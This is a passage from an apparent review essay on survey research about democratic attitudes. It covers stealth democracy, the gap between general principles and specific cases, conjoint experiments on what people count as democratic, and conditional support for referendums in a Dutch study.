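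The most surprising result was that people who agreed more with the stealth items were more likely to accept. If they agreed because they wanted to be left alone, they should have been the most likely to refuse. Judging by the published coefficient, a stealth score one standard deviation higher went with about 17% higher odds of accepting. But stealth scores did not predict who turned up, either among those who accepted or among everyone asked. People with stealth beliefs therefore did not stay away more than others, and there is no good evidence that they came more often.

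When the invitation was hypothetical, people with high stealth scores were indifferent to meeting a member of Congress, while others found the idea attractive. Neblo and colleagues think a real invitation changes people's minds about the person who sends it. Someone who assumes politicians don't care what he thinks learns that this one has set aside an hour to ask him. People may also have accepted because they wanted to tell a politician they considered corrupt what they thought of him. Neblo and colleagues reply that this motive should have made the hypothetical session attractive as well.

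The two surveys had different respondents, which could explain the reversal. To check this, the researchers invited another group to discuss immigration with a nonpartisan expert. Stealth scores made no detectable difference to whether people accepted, which fits the idea that the politician's invitation matters. But the analysis covered only 192 people and would have missed a modest effect.

Other results also fit badly with the stealth democracy thesis. People who trusted government more were more likely to accept the invitation, although under that thesis they should have less reason to take part. Dislike of conflict made only a small difference. Of the people who said that political arguments make them uncomfortable, 60% were still willing to meet their representative.

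Neblo and colleagues also asked the 17% who had little interest in the imaginary session why they felt that way. The most common reason, given by 42%, was that they didn't know enough to take part. Only 15% said that politics didn't interest them, and 4% said that everyone already knows what to do. The 4% figure is some evidence against the claim that people find debate pointless because they believe in a public consensus, though it comes from a small group.

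Ninety-six percent of the people who attended said they would like to do it again, though they were also the people most likely to enjoy it. We can't tell from the invitation who they thought should decide. The sessions were consultations, and the member of Congress then voted as he or she saw fit. Dennis might happily spend an hour telling the mayor about the bus routes and then want her to settle the car ban herself. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse underestimated how many people want to be heard, but people can want that and still prefer to leave the decision to someone else.

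### Leaders who bend the rules

Neblo and colleagues argue that people who give stealth answers would like more democracy if they could get it. Andrew Bloeser and three colleagues at Allegheny College suspect that some of these people want less democracy. For *Are Stealth Democrats Really Committed to Democracy?*, they surveyed 1,500 Americans online in November 2018. They used three of the four stealth items, leaving out the one about business people because it might have reminded respondents of Donald Trump.

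Bloeser and colleagues also wrote five statements about leaders. One was that leaders must sometimes bend the rules to protect "people like you", and another was that they should shut down news organizations they believe are undermining American values. The other three concerned cracking down on people who undermine those values, using rough language about groups that won't work hard, and attacking the reputations of rivals. They call support for such behavior a preference for protective leaders.

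The researchers put every score on a scale from 0 to 1. Before they took views about leaders into account, people who were most uncomfortable with political argument scored 0.08 higher on the stealth items than people who were least uncomfortable, about the same difference that Hibbing and Theiss-Morse had found. When they added support for protective leaders to the analysis, the strongest supporters of such leaders scored 0.38 higher than the strongest opponents, and the effect of discomfort shrank. The explained share of the variation in stealth scores rose from 7% to 27%.

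People who disliked political argument were more likely to give stealth answers only if they also supported protective leaders. People with both attitudes had the highest stealth scores.

This is a problem for the benign reading of the stealth items, in which people want caring officials with nothing to gain so that they can safely stop paying attention. A leader who bends the rules for his own supporters is close to the opposite of a disinterested one. If Dennis wants the council to stop talking because he is sure it will then do what bus drivers want, he doesn't object to politicians taking sides, as long as they take his. His preference depends on the result he expects, and he might start to value debate if the other side won.

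The gap between 0.38 and 0.08 probably overstates the difference, however. Agreement raised the score on all three stealth items and all five statements about leaders, and respondents had no middle option, so acquiescence bias could create a link where none exists. The items also overlap in content, since wanting officials to stop talking and act is close to wanting a tough leader who cracks down. The researchers also used only one statement to measure discomfort, which is less reliable than using five.

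Bloeser and colleagues addressed one objection by repeating the analysis with only the statements about bending rules and attacking rivals, which don't mention American values. The effect fell to 0.28 but was still large. This check doesn't address acquiescence, because agreeing with the statements again raised both scores. Balanced statements like the sunshine items would have helped.

Bloeser and colleagues questioned each person only once, so even a perfectly measured link would not show which view came first. Dennis may have wanted a strong leader first and picked up his impatience with debate from the leader's speeches. Or he may have lost patience with two years of council meetings and concluded that only a strong leader could end them. He may also be angry about something else and agree with any statement that sounds angry. A panel survey could show which view changed first, but that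 would not settle whether one caused the other.

Bloeser and colleagues say they can't know whether the stealth democrats of the 1990s would have supported rule-bending leaders, or whether the link emerged later. The statements in their study also used the language of the American right, and the researchers could not test whether people on the left would excuse a rule-bending leader of their own.

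Muhlberger's earlier study makes it less likely that the link was new in 2018. He found that authoritarianism, the belief that people should obey authority without much question, strongly explained stealth beliefs among 568 Pittsburgh residents and 99 young Canadians. He suggests that authoritarians can tolerate democracy if they believe the public has a single will, which a strong leader carries out. They can maintain this belief by counting only like-minded people as the real public.

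In the 2018 survey, by contrast, the figure for authoritarianism was only 0.06. Different measures may explain this. Bloeser and colleagues asked people to choose between qualities in a child, such as obedience and self-reliance, so nobody could score high just by agreeing. Muhlberger used broader measures that included support for punishing deviants and for the dominance of some groups over others. His respondents had also all signed up for public discussions. It seems safe to conclude that some people who give stealth answers want a protector or a boss, but neither study shows that most do.

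### Which experts people have in mind

The stealth item on experts leaves respondents to decide who the experts are. One person may think of a doctor in a public health agency, another of a banker who sets interest rates, and a third of anyone who isn't a politician. Agencies staffed by experts already carry out much government policy, so a respondent who agrees with the item may be endorsing the existing arrangement without wanting to give experts more power.

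In a large American election survey in 2014, Kathryn VanderMolen asked more precise questions about expert decision making and placed the experts in a contemporary context. She reports in *Stealth Democracy Revisited* (2017) that support for expert decision making weakened under these conditions and appeared shallow. This fits the drop to 13% that Neblo and colleagues found when they offered a middle option. Both results suggest that the preference for experts is weak, which is different from being inconsistent.

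VanderMolen did agree with Hibbing and Theiss-Morse that citizens are not strongly attached to the usual forms of democratic participation. People who are weakly attached to experts may therefore not be strongly attached to participation either.

Republicans and Democrats also understand the word "experts" differently. In the 2018 survey, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to give stealth answers, but less likely once Bloeser and colleagues controlled for support for protective leaders. That reversal disappeared when they left out the item on experts. They point out that many on the American right have come to distrust expertise. A conservative who wants less debate and a liberal who wants more science in government can therefore get the same stealth score.

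### Finland, Spain and Britain

European researchers have used the stealth items too. In Finland, Åsa Bengtsson and Mikko Mattila found in 2009 that people on the political right were more supportive of stealth democracy, a pattern that Bloeser and colleagues say is common in this research. In Spain, Sebastián Lavezzolo and Luis Ramiro studied whether stealth attitudes affected support for new parties that rose after the 2008 financial crisis. In *Stealth democracy and the support for new and challenger parties*, they describe these attitudes as both a preference for delegation, efficiency and experts and a reaction against "politics as usual". Agreement with the stealth items should fall when people get a government they like if it is mostly protest, but not if it mostly reflects a lasting wish for quiet government.

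The British research comes closest to finding the people whom Hibbing and Theiss-Morse describe. Webb's *Who is willing to participate, and how?* separates two kinds of citizen who distrust the political elite. Dissatisfied democrats are interested in politics, feel able to influence it and want to take part more. Stealth democrats are mostly the opposite, yet they like the idea of direct democracy. Dissatisfied democrats are the more common kind in Britain.

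Neither stealth democrats nor dissatisfied democrats showed much inclination to vote in a national referendum. This fits the original thesis rather well for stealth democrats, who are supposed to want a power that they seldom have to use. It is harder to explain for dissatisfied democrats, who had said that they wanted to participate. But one referendum is a poor test, because people may not vote when the question doesn't interest them.

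Webb, Bale and Taggart also brought a small sample of British citizens together to discuss politics. In *Deliberative Versus Parliamentary Democracy in the UK*, they report no obvious sign that stealth democrats enjoyed the discussion less than dissatisfied democrats did, or that their political confidence suffered. As in the American invitation experiment, people who say they want less political talk don't seem to mind it much when someone invites them to talk.

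Stealth democrats are not the only people who like direct democracy, so support for more referendums is hard to interpret. *Do populist leaning citizens support direct democracy* (2019), an article on the LSE's blog, distinguishes people who see referendums as a last resort for stopping a bad government from populists, who want the people directly involved in politics. It uses a survey of 4,000 people in France, Germany, Switzerland and Britain to study populist attitudes separately from stealth ones. Someone who wants referendums only as a last resort may be content with one in a decade, whereas a populist might resent having so few.

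A recent experiment examined people's feelings about debate without using the stealth items. Lacey, Johnston and colleagues asked 5,303 people in the United States, England, Germany and Italy about politicians who break democratic norms. People disapproved more of violations of deliberative norms, which govern how politicians should argue, than of threats to the core institutions of electoral democracy. The result was similar in all four countries. The paper, *Do citizens care more about deliberative values than electoral democracy?*, was posted in August 2026 and has not yet been peer reviewed.

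This suggests that the public does not regard political debate as worthless, since people who saw no point in debate would have little reason to care how politicians conduct it. But people who hate conflict might also condemn a politician who argues badly, because he makes the quarrel worse, so respondents could be defending good debate or wishing for less of it. The ranking is worrying either way, because a politician who threatens free elections can do more lasting damage than one who is rude or unfair in an argument.

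## What lies behind agreement on democratic principles

Political theorists in the 1950s commonly held that a democracy needs near-universal agreement on its basic principles. James Prothro and Charles Grigg complained that their colleagues had not checked whether such agreement existed. Theorists had reasoned that because citizens of a democracy ought to believe certain things, they did believe them. Theorists also disagreed about what those beliefs were. One wanted democratic attitudes to be held as absolutes, while another thought democrats had to reject the idea that there is only one truth. Prothro and Grigg (1960), in *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, asked American voters about that idea, and the answers were closer to an even split than to a consensus for or against it.

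### Agreement on the principle and division over the case

Prothro and Grigg asked a random sample of 1% of the registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida, whether they agreed with five general statements. One was that democracy is the best form of government. Two concerned majority rule, one of them being that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy. The other two were that minorities should be free to criticize the majority's decisions and to try to win the majority over. Agreement ranged from 94.7% to 98.0%.

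Ten more statements applied these principles to particular cases. For each statement, the table gives a shortened version, the answer Prothro and Grigg thought followed from the principles, and the cities where most voters gave the opposite answer.

| Statement | Answer that fits the principles | Where most voters gave the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only well-informed people should vote in a city referendum | Disagree | Tallahassee |
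| Only taxpayers should vote in a referendum on tax-supported projects | Disagree | Both cities |
| White people should not let a legally elected Black mayor take office | Disagree | Neither |
| People should not let a legally elected Communist mayor take office | Disagree | Both cities |
| The American Medical Association has a right to get doctors to vote as a bloc | Agree | Both cities |
| A person should be allowed to make a speech against churches and religion | Agree | Neither |
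| A person should be allowed to make a speech for government ownership of big industries | Agree | Neither |
| A Communist should be allowed to make a speech for communism | Agree | Tallahassee |
| A Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor | Disagree | Neither |
| A Communist should not be allowed to run for mayor | Disagree | Both cities |

None of the ten reached 90% agreement. Even where most voters gave the democratic answer, the minority could be large. In Tallahassee, 42% said a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor. Prothro and Grigg had chosen a sample that should have favored agreement, since it consisted of registered voters in two university towns. A national sample might have been more divided.

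They set a strict standard for agreement, counting any result between 25% and 75% as closer to discord than to consensus. A city where 74% would let an atheist speak would have failed it. But the table does not depend on that standard, because it shows where a majority gave the undemocratic answer.

National polling had found something similar two decades earlier. According to Gallup's *Tolerance of Free Speech Had Its Limits*, 96% of Americans said in 1938 that they believed in freedom of speech, but only 40% would allow radicals to hold meetings and express their views, and 36% would allow communists to do so. Since 57% opposed letting communists meet, at least 53% must have said they believed in free speech while opposing it for communists.

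More education narrowed the gap but did not close it. Better-educated voters gave the democratic answer more often than less-educated voters on all ten statements, and the difference remained after Prothro and Grigg allowed for income and city. Yet 75.8% of the highly educated voters in Ann Arbor, and 81.5% in Tallahassee, wanted only taxpayers to vote on tax-supported projects. If the highly educated voters in Ann Arbor accepted the statement about equal influence as widely as the whole sample did, at least 70% of them held both views.

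### Whether the answers are inconsistent

Acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with any statement, accounts for some of the gap. Agreeing was the democratic answer to all five general statements but to only four of the ten applications, so someone who agreed with everything would appear more democratic on the general statements. However, most voters in both cities rejected the statement about doctors, and most in Tallahassee rejected the one about a Communist's speech. A tendency to agree would have made those answers more democratic.

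The statement about doctors is a doubtful test. Prothro and Grigg reasoned that doctors, like everyone else, have a right to influence policy. But someone might object to a wealthy profession voting as a bloc because they want all citizens to have an equal chance of influence.

Democratic principles can also conflict with each other. A voter who believes in majority rule may want to keep an elected Communist out of office because he expects the Communist to abolish elections. McClosky (1964), in *Consensus and Ideology in American Politics*, suggests in a footnote that such ambivalence could come from democratic ideology itself, since no part can be enforced absolutely without infringing another. Prothro and Grigg grant that good arguments exist for the answers they marked as undemocratic, and claim only that these answers contradict the principles as worded, which allow no exceptions.

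Perhaps few people held the principles without exceptions. One voter might accept equal political rights for everyone except Communists, another for everyone except people who pay no tax, and another for white people only. All of them could agree with the general statement, because the interviewer did not ask about exceptions. Their agreement would be real but much narrower than a reader might infer from the 95% figure.

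Prothro and Grigg infer that people who would silence Communists are expressing dislike of Communists, since the same people support free speech in general. On that reading, their support for the procedure depends on who benefits from it. The taxpayer statement is harder to explain that way, because it doesn't name an unpopular group. Local law often did restrict such votes to taxpayers, so many people may have approved a familiar arrangement without comparing it with the principle they had just endorsed. That would be plain inconsistency. (It would also have suited any taxpayer who wanted to keep his bill down.)

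### The people who keep to the rules

Prothro and Grigg hoped to find at least one group that agreed on both the principles and the cases. They called its members the "carriers of the creed" and expected them to be the highly educated. The hypothesis failed because educated voters in both cities were closer to an even split than to unanimity on half the statements.

Herbert McClosky, a political scientist at Berkeley, looked for the carriers among people active in politics, whom he called influentials, and compared them with the general public. *Measurement and Theory of Democratic Attitudes*, a set of lecture slides on his work, summarizes the results. Both groups overwhelmingly supported abstract principles but gave much less support to specific applications. They differed mainly on the "rules of the game", which influentials widely accepted, while agreement among the public fell short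 of the 75% that counted as consensus.

The idea that an educated leadership sustains democracy by upholding its norms is now often credited to McClosky, as in *Freedom of Speech in the Post-Floyd Era*. His results don't have to contradict the earlier failure to find a group that upholds these norms, because practice may teach people to apply a principle in a way that schooling does not. An educated resident of Ann Arbor may never have needed the rules of politics, but a party activist works under them all the time and expects to lose sometimes.

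If much of the public would deny rights to unpopular groups, democracy's survival is puzzling. Prothro and Grigg argue that people with undemocratic opinions are mostly too apathetic to act on them. A few months before the survey, a Black candidate had campaigned actively for mayor of Tallahassee, and white residents made no effort to stop him, despite the 42% who objected to such a candidacy in the survey. Prothro and Grigg agree with Carl Friedrich, who argued in 1942 that democracy rests on habits of behavior more than on conscious agreement.

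A single campaign is weak evidence for this. White voters may not have interfered with the candidate because they expected to outvote him and so had no reason to break the rules. The people who gave the illiberal answers were also registered voters, so they were not the most apathetic residents. Prothro and Grigg acknowledge that apathy protects a democracy only while its leaders act democratically. They write that during the school desegregation crisis in Little Rock, leaders encouraged undemocratic action and people followed them.

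Another drawback of apathy is that a public too passive to threaten democracy may also be too passive to protect it. A person who won't make the effort to stop a candidate he dislikes probably won't make the effort to defend one either.

### What people mean by democracy

People who agree that democracy is good may have different things in mind. Nira Data's *Democracy Perception Index 2025* (2025) reports on interviews with more than 111,000 people in 100 countries. Over two thirds said it was very or extremely important for their country to be a democracy, and the share ranged from 89% in Greece to 42% in Jamaica. The survey also asked people to choose democracy's most important purpose from a list of four.

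In 52 countries, the most common choice was improving living standards and well-being. Choosing the government freely was the most common choice in only 19 countries, including Britain, and protecting individual rights in 16, including the United States. In the remaining 13, which include both Norway and Vietnam, people most often chose a fair and peaceful society. With four options, an answer can rank first with little more than a quarter of responses, so a country's top answer may not be what most people there chose.

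Nira Data also asked people how well their governments delivered on eight democratic principles, including freedom of speech and the separation of powers. The average score in China was 3.1 out of 5, the same as in Australia. Chinese respondents may have answered cautiously or expected less. People's finances seem to matter too. Europeans whose economic situation had improved gave an average of 3.37, while those whose situation had worsened gave 2.67.

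Some scholars think people disagree even about what democracy means. Kirsch and Welzel argued in 2019 that authoritarian notions of democracy are common around the world. People who hold such notions think obedience to rulers is part of what makes a country democratic. They could tell a pollster that they strongly support democracy and mean a government that most political scientists would call a dictatorship.

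The best evidence against this comes from Chu, Williamson and Yeung's *People Consistently View Elections and Civil Liberties as Key Components of Democracy* (2024). In 2023 they surveyed 6,150 people in Egypt, India, Italy, Japan, Thailand and the United States. Each respondent saw three pairs of imaginary countries and chose the more democratic country in each pair. The descriptions covered nine features, including elections, civil liberties, limits on the leader, economic equality and how far citizens obey the government. The researchers independently assigned each feature one of three values at random.

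This design, called a conjoint experiment, separates features that people normally assume go together. If someone says that Norway is democratic, we can't tell whether they are thinking of its elections or its living standards. In the experiment, a country with free elections was as likely to be unequal as equal, so Chu and colleagues could measure the effect of each feature separately.

Respondents were 17 percentage points more likely to pick a country as the more democratic one if it had free and fair elections than if it had no elections. Strong protection of civil liberties raised the chance by about 16 points compared with no protection. Equal rights for men and women added 14 points, and economic equality added 10. How much citizens obeyed the government made little difference, and respondents didn't think a leader free of checks made a country more democratic.

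The effect of elections ranged from 13 to 20 points across the six countries, and both elections and liberties were among the top three features in every country, including Egypt. The results were also similar for young and old, left and right, people with and without a college education, and people who preferred China or the United States as a world power. If authoritarian notions of democracy were widespread, they should have shown up in at least one of these groups.

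The 17-point effect of having free elections rather than none is about a quarter of what it would be if respondents had looked only at elections. Respondents who did that, and guessed when the two countries matched, would pick a country with free elections five times in six and a country without elections one time in six, a difference of 67 points. Elections mattered more than almost anything else, but respondents as a group gave a lot of weight to the other features too. Careless answers would also have shrunk every effect.

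The 2025 survey of 100 countries doesn't contradict this, because how people define democracy is different from why they want it. People can recognize a democracy by its elections and want one because they expect it to raise their standard of living. They understand what the word means, but their support is instrumental, and they may lose interest in democracy if their standard of living doesn't rise.

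However, the experiment does little to explain the gap that Prothro and Grigg found. Respondents read that a country's elections were "freely and fairly contested" or "biased", so they didn't have to judge fairness themselves. Outside a survey, people usually argue about whether a particular rule is fair. A Tallahassee voter who wanted only taxpayers to vote could have called the country with free and fair elections more democratic while considering his own restriction fair. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that they described democracy abstractly, and suggest studying which concrete features make people regard an election as free and fair.

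### Recognizing a principle, ranking it and paying for it

People can know what democracy is without being committed to it, so even a convinced monarchist could have done very well in the experiment. Suppose Dennis compares two towns, one where residents elect the council and one where a wealthy family appoints it. If he says the first is more democratic, he recognizes the principle. If he says he would rather live there even though the other town has better buses, he ranks the principle above something else he wants. Neither answer requires him to give anything up. He would do that if, for example, he accepted an elected council's decision to cancel his bus route when a friend in the wealthy family could have saved it.

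Someone can do any of these without doing the next. Asking people whether democracy is important comes closest to testing recognition, though it also measures some approval. It doesn't show what they would give up for it.

Chu, Williamson and Yeung (2025), in *Are People Willing to Trade Away Democracy for Desirable Outcomes?*, tested how people in the same six countries rank democracy against other desirable outcomes. The sample sizes match those in the first study, so the respondents were probably the same people. This time they chose which of two imaginary countries they would rather be born and grow up in. The descriptions covered ten features, including how leaders come to power, how safe the country is, its health care, and whether the respondent would be rich or poor.

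People again preferred countries with free and fair elections. They were 14 to 21 points less likely to choose a country whose leaders instead came to power through unfair elections, inheritance, a military coup or the choice of a small elite. Only safety mattered as much, with a gap of 21 points between very safe and very dangerous countries. People were 12 points more likely to choose a country where they would be personally wealthy than one where they would be poor.

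Civil liberties counted for nearly as much as elections when people judged how democratic a country was, but when they chose where to live, liberties counted for about 12 points, no more than personal wealth, and limits on the leader counted for 7. The two experiments used different lists and wordings, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, the change in order suggests that many people see free speech as essential to democracy but don't put it near the top of what they want from a country.

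Chu and colleagues then looked at how people weighed free elections against other goods. In most cases, people preferred a country with free elections and worse outcomes, such as poor health care or widespread corruption, to one with better outcomes and no free elections. The exception was safety, where people generally preferred a very safe country without free elections to a very dangerous one with them. That comparison is extreme, so choosing safety doesn't seem enough to show that someone's commitment to elections is thin.

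Chu and colleagues cite other research with similar findings. Adserà and others estimate that people would choose a country without free elections only if their own income at least tripled. Two recent studies, by Neundorf and others and by Ferrer and others, found strong commitment to elections but weaker commitment to limits on those in power. This pattern has appeared in several experiments by different teams, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people support elections in name only.

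Still, nobody in these experiments actually lost income or moved to a dangerous country. Most people who accepted Neblo and colleagues' invitation and got a place didn't turn up, and people may similarly overstate how much income they would give up. But answers can also understate people's commitment to democratic principles, since voters in Tallahassee treated the Black candidate better than their answers would have predicted.

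### Voting for a leader and leaving him to it

Limits on the leader had the weakest effect of the democratic features in both experiments. When people judged how democratic a country was, having a leader who had to respect the legislature and courts added 7 to 14 points, depending on the respondents' country. Chu and colleagues conclude that weakening these checks is less likely to provoke the public than canceling elections or suppressing liberties.

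FrameWorks Institute's *Navigating Public Thinking about Democracy* (2025) offers one explanation. The institute, an American organization that studies how people understand public issues, held focus groups in February 2025 about the state of the country and the new Trump administration. Participants talked a lot about Donald Trump and Elon Musk, but hardly at all about Congress, the courts or the Constitution. FrameWorks calls this way of thinking "personalism" because it treats the government as simply the people in charge.

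Participants were angry that Musk had so much power without having been elected. They mostly did not question how Trump used his power, because he had won an election. One said that the country had spoken and that there wasn't much anyone could do. Someone who thinks like this holds the democratic principle that power should come from winning an election, and applies it firmly to Musk, but has little to say about what a president may do after winning.

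Focus groups are small, and FrameWorks Institute openly wants to strengthen resistance to authoritarianism, which may affect what its researchers notice. The discussion also began with the state of the country, and people who don't mention the courts in that context may still have views about them. Even so, the findings fit well with the experiments and with Hibbing and Theiss-Morse's earlier picture of a public that cares about leaders' motives and knows little about institutions.

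They may also help explain why people approve of systems that seem incompatible. Bright Line Watch's *Accelerated transgressions in the second Trump presidency* (2025) reports a survey of 2,750 Americans. Among Republicans whose main loyalty was to Trump rather than the party, 55% said that having "a strong leader who does not have to bother with Congress" was a good way to govern. Some of them may care little for democracy. Others may think that a leader who has won an election already has all the permission he needs, and so see no conflict between such a leader and democracy.

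Other combinations are easier to reconcile. Chu and colleagues cite a 2017 Pew Research Center report whose title describes broad global support for both representative and direct democracy. Switzerland has an elected parliament and frequent referendums, and a person could reasonably want the same. They could also want experts to set interest rates under a law that parliament can change. In the experiment on what makes a country democratic, it made little difference how much influence unelected experts had, so most respondents apparently didn't see expert influence as a threat to democracy.

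The contradiction appears only when someone wants two bodies to have the last word on the same question, as Dennis did with the assembly and the council. We can't tell from separate ratings whether people want this or want one body to advise and the other to decide. Nor do high national averages for two systems show that the same people approved of both. Some of the overlap between support for elected government and support for experts probably reflects a sensible wish for a mixture, but we don't know how much.

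### When a principle gets in the way of one's party

Almost everyone wants income and safety. Party competition is a harder test of support for democratic rules, because a violation that hurts one side usually helps the other.

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, asked 520 experts in January and February 2025 which recent events threatened it. Ninety-five percent named Trump's pardons for people charged over the January 6 attack on the Capitol, and 93% named his dismissal of at least twelve inspectors general without the legally required notice. The group then asked the public about these and other actions by Trump and Joe Biden. At least 70% of Republicans approved of each Trump action on the list, while most Democrats disapproved.

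Many Republicans may have seen no threat to democracy, rather than knowingly putting their party ahead of it. Republicans rated American democracy 59 out of 100, up slightly since the election, while Democrats' rating fell from 60 to 49. Some Republicans probably approved of the policy and didn't think about the procedure. Others may have rejected the experts' judgment or suspected the experts of favoring the Democrats.

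The survey also does not show that Democrats would have been more principled. Between 60% and 91% of them approved of each of Biden's actions, but fewer than one in ten experts rated any of those actions a serious threat, so Democrats did not face the same choice. To compare the two parties, researchers would have to ask members of each about the same violation by their own side.

In 2020, Graham and Svolik used hypothetical elections to test whether Americans would abandon democratic principles for partisan gain, and concluded that only a small fraction put those principles first when they voted. This doesn't contradict the finding that people rank elections above most other goods when choosing a country to grow up in, because someone making that choice has no party there yet. A voter choosing between two candidates knows which side a broken rule would help, and may have to accept higher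 taxes to support the candidate who respects the rules.

It is still hard to tell a voter who knowingly trades away a democratic principle from one who doesn't think his side has broken it. Chu and colleagues review research suggesting that partisans often convince themselves that their own politicians are defending democracy. Bright Line Watch found some limits to this, since even among Republicans, the share who thought the country met the standard of keeping investigations of public officials free of political influence fell by 12 points between November 2024 and February 2025. But a voter who believes his party is saving democracy doesn't think he is giving anything up, and reminding him how much democracy matters may make him support the party more.

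## Support for a procedure that depends on the expected result

Excusing a broken democratic rule because it helps one's own party is an extreme way of putting the result first. A milder way is to choose between lawful procedures based on which seems likely to deliver what one wants. Referendums are useful for studying this because people who think they know what most voters want can predict the vote. The decision of an expert panel is much harder to guess.

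Support for a referendum is instrumental if it depends on that prediction and intrinsic if it doesn't. Instrumental support need not be selfish. For example, a rich man might want a referendum on higher unemployment benefits because he expects the unemployed to win it, even though he will help pay for them. Many people probably have both kinds of reason, so the useful question is how much each matters.

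It also matters whether a survey asks about one referendum or about referendums in general. Dennis may like referendums but think the car ban is a bad subject for one, or he may dislike them and still want one on the ban because his side would win. General support can also depend on expected results, because someone who thinks most people agree with him about most things can expect to win most referendums. Werner found that Dutch people who believed their fellow citizens generally shared their opinions were also more supportive of referendums in general. She cites an American panel survey in which Smith, Tolbert and Keller found that people became keener on a national referendum right after their side lost an election. They may have wanted another way to win, or they may have been expressing disapproval of the election.

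Werner points out in *They only like citizen involvement if they win!* that measures like the stealth and sunshine items can't separate people who want citizens to have a more equal say from people who want better results for themselves.

### How a steady total can hide conditional support

Suppose half of the 100 voters in Dennis's town want the car ban and half don't. On each side, 90% support a referendum if they expect to win, and 50% if they expect to lose. Everyone bases their expectation on the same local poll.

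| | Supporters of a referendum if the ban is expected to win | Supporters of a referendum if the ban is expected to lose |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 who want the ban | 45 | 25 |
| The 50 who don't | 25 | 45 |
| Total | 70 | 70 |

A reporter who saw only the totals would conclude that 70% of the town firmly supports a referendum. In fact, at least 40 people have a view that depends on who is expected to win. If nobody supports a referendum only when they expect to lose it, which would be an odd attitude, then the 25 on each side who support it as likely losers also support it as likely winners. So 50 people support it in both cases, 40 support it only if they expect to win, and 10 never do. (Without that assumption, the number who support it in both cases could be as low as 40.)

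The changes cancel out exactly only because the two sides are the same size, but most of them still cancel out when the sides are unequal. If 60 people want the ban and 40 don't, total support is 74 when the ban is expected to win and 66 when it is expected to lose. The total differs by only 8, even though 40 people have changed their answer. A pollster can detect these changes by recording which side each respondent is on, but not by asking only about support for a referendum.

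### Ten Dutch proposals

In July 2017, Werner asked 1,289 members of a Dutch online panel about binding referendums on ten proposals. Six were national: higher taxes on high incomes, an end to patients' share of health care costs, more migrants, abortion after the third month, more money for unemployed people, and higher pensions. The other four were local: banning cars from the center of the respondent's municipality, employing more police there, reserving more homes for social housing, and putting home care under public regulation.

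For each proposal, she asked people whether they wanted a referendum on it, then whether they supported it, and finally whether they thought most people in the Netherlands agreed with them. She asked about the referendum first to avoid hinting at the connection she was looking for.

Werner expected instrumental support to take two forms. People who think they are in the majority should want a referendum because they expect to win. People who favor a proposal should also want a referendum more than people who oppose it, because every proposal would have changed the status quo. A vote might give supporters the change they want, while opponents already have the policy they prefer, so they have little to gain from a vote and could lose that policy.

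When Werner asked about referendums in general, 60% of respondents favored them for important national decisions and 65% for local ones. Support was lower when the question named one of ten particular proposals. Only 257 people, or 20%, opposed none of the ten referendums, and 200 favored none. The remaining 832, or 65%, favored at least one and opposed at least one. Werner calls them switchers, though they answered all the questions in one survey and had not necessarily changed their minds.

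The 65% figure counts as a switcher anyone who favored at least one of the ten referendums and opposed at least one other, so it may include people who answered carelessly. Someone who favors all ten but has a 5% chance of marking the wrong side of the scale each time has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of being counted as a switcher. The figure also doesn't show why people favored some referendums and opposed others.

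### Comparing people with themselves

To find out why, Werner used a model that splits each respondent's opinion of a proposal into two parts. One is the person's average opinion across the proposals, and the other is how far his opinion of this proposal lies above or below that average. Leaving out the control variables, the model is:

support for a referendum on this proposal = *a* + *b*₁ × (the person's average opinion) + *b*₂ × (opinion of this proposal − the person's average opinion) + error

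Suppose Dennis's average opinion is 4 on the seven-point scale, but he gives the car ban a 2 and higher pensions a 6. The second part is −2 for the car ban and +2 for pensions. If *b*₂ is positive, the model predicts that he will want a referendum on pensions more than one on the car ban. *b*₁ compares Dennis with other people. If it is positive, people who like most of the proposals want referendums more than people who like few of them. Werner split the belief that one is in the majority in the same way, which gave her four coefficients in all.

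Comparing one person's answers across issues is a stronger test than comparing different people. People who want a lot of change may also be angry with politicians, and that anger could be why they want referendums. Werner controlled for trust in institutions, political interest, education and stealth democracy beliefs, among other things, but she could control only for what she had measured. A respondent has the same education and the same general anger with politicians when he answers about pensions as when he answers about cars, so neither can explain why he wants a referendum on one but not the other.

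All four coefficients were positive and statistically significant. People were more supportive of a referendum on proposals they favored than on those they liked less, and more supportive when they thought most people agreed with them. The two considerations seemed to work separately, since thinking they were in the majority mattered about as much to people who felt strongly about a proposal as to those who did not.

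When Werner took both considerations out of the model, the share of variation it explained fell from 25% to 17%. They therefore account for about a third of what the model explains. That third includes differences between people as well as changes in one person's support from issue to issue, so it doesn't measure the typical size of those changes. The full model leaves three quarters of the variation unexplained, and other reasons and careless answers could account for much of the rest.

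A general liking for referendums also predicted support for particular ones. But when Werner added this general attitude to the model, the effects of favoring the proposal and expecting a majority barely changed. Someone can sincerely support referendums and still be keener on the ones he expects to win.

### What the Dutch survey leaves open

Comparing the same person's answers across proposals controls for differences between people but not for differences between proposals. The control variables in Werner's main model don't account for those either, because they describe only the respondents. If higher pensions are popular, for example, most people will favor them and correctly think that others do too. If people also want a referendum on pensions because the question is easy to understand, their support for the referendum could wrongly appear instrumental in the model.

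Werner's separate analyses of each proposal partly address this, because everyone in each analysis was judging the same subject. People who believed they were in the majority were still more supportive of a referendum on eight of the ten proposals. The result was borderline for taxes and not significant for social housing. Favoring the proposal also mattered for eight proposals. These analyses compare different people, so they lose the main model's advantage, but the two methods have different weaknesses and mostly agree, which is reassuring.

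One exception was the proposal to ban cars. Dutch people who favored a ban were not detectably keener on a referendum about it than people who opposed the ban, although thinking they were in the majority did make a difference. The other exception was migration, where people who wanted more migrants were less likely to want a referendum. Werner's explanation is that people who oppose migration tend to like referendums in general.

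Werner also could not establish which opinion came first. People who want a referendum on pensions may persuade themselves that everyone agrees with them about pensions. She thinks this is less plausible than the reverse, but acknowledges that she can't rule it out from her survey.

The main analysis left out people who said they didn't know, so it used 8,847 of a possible 12,890 answers. In a separate check, Werner found that people who didn't know what others thought were no keener on a referendum than people who thought they were in the minority. This suggests that the hope of winning increases support, not that the fear of losing reduces it.

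Both considerations mattered less to highly educated people than to less educated ones. Werner suggests that educated people may have more principled views on referendums, but she looked for this difference only after her main analysis and asks readers to treat the finding with caution.

### Expecting to win in Germany

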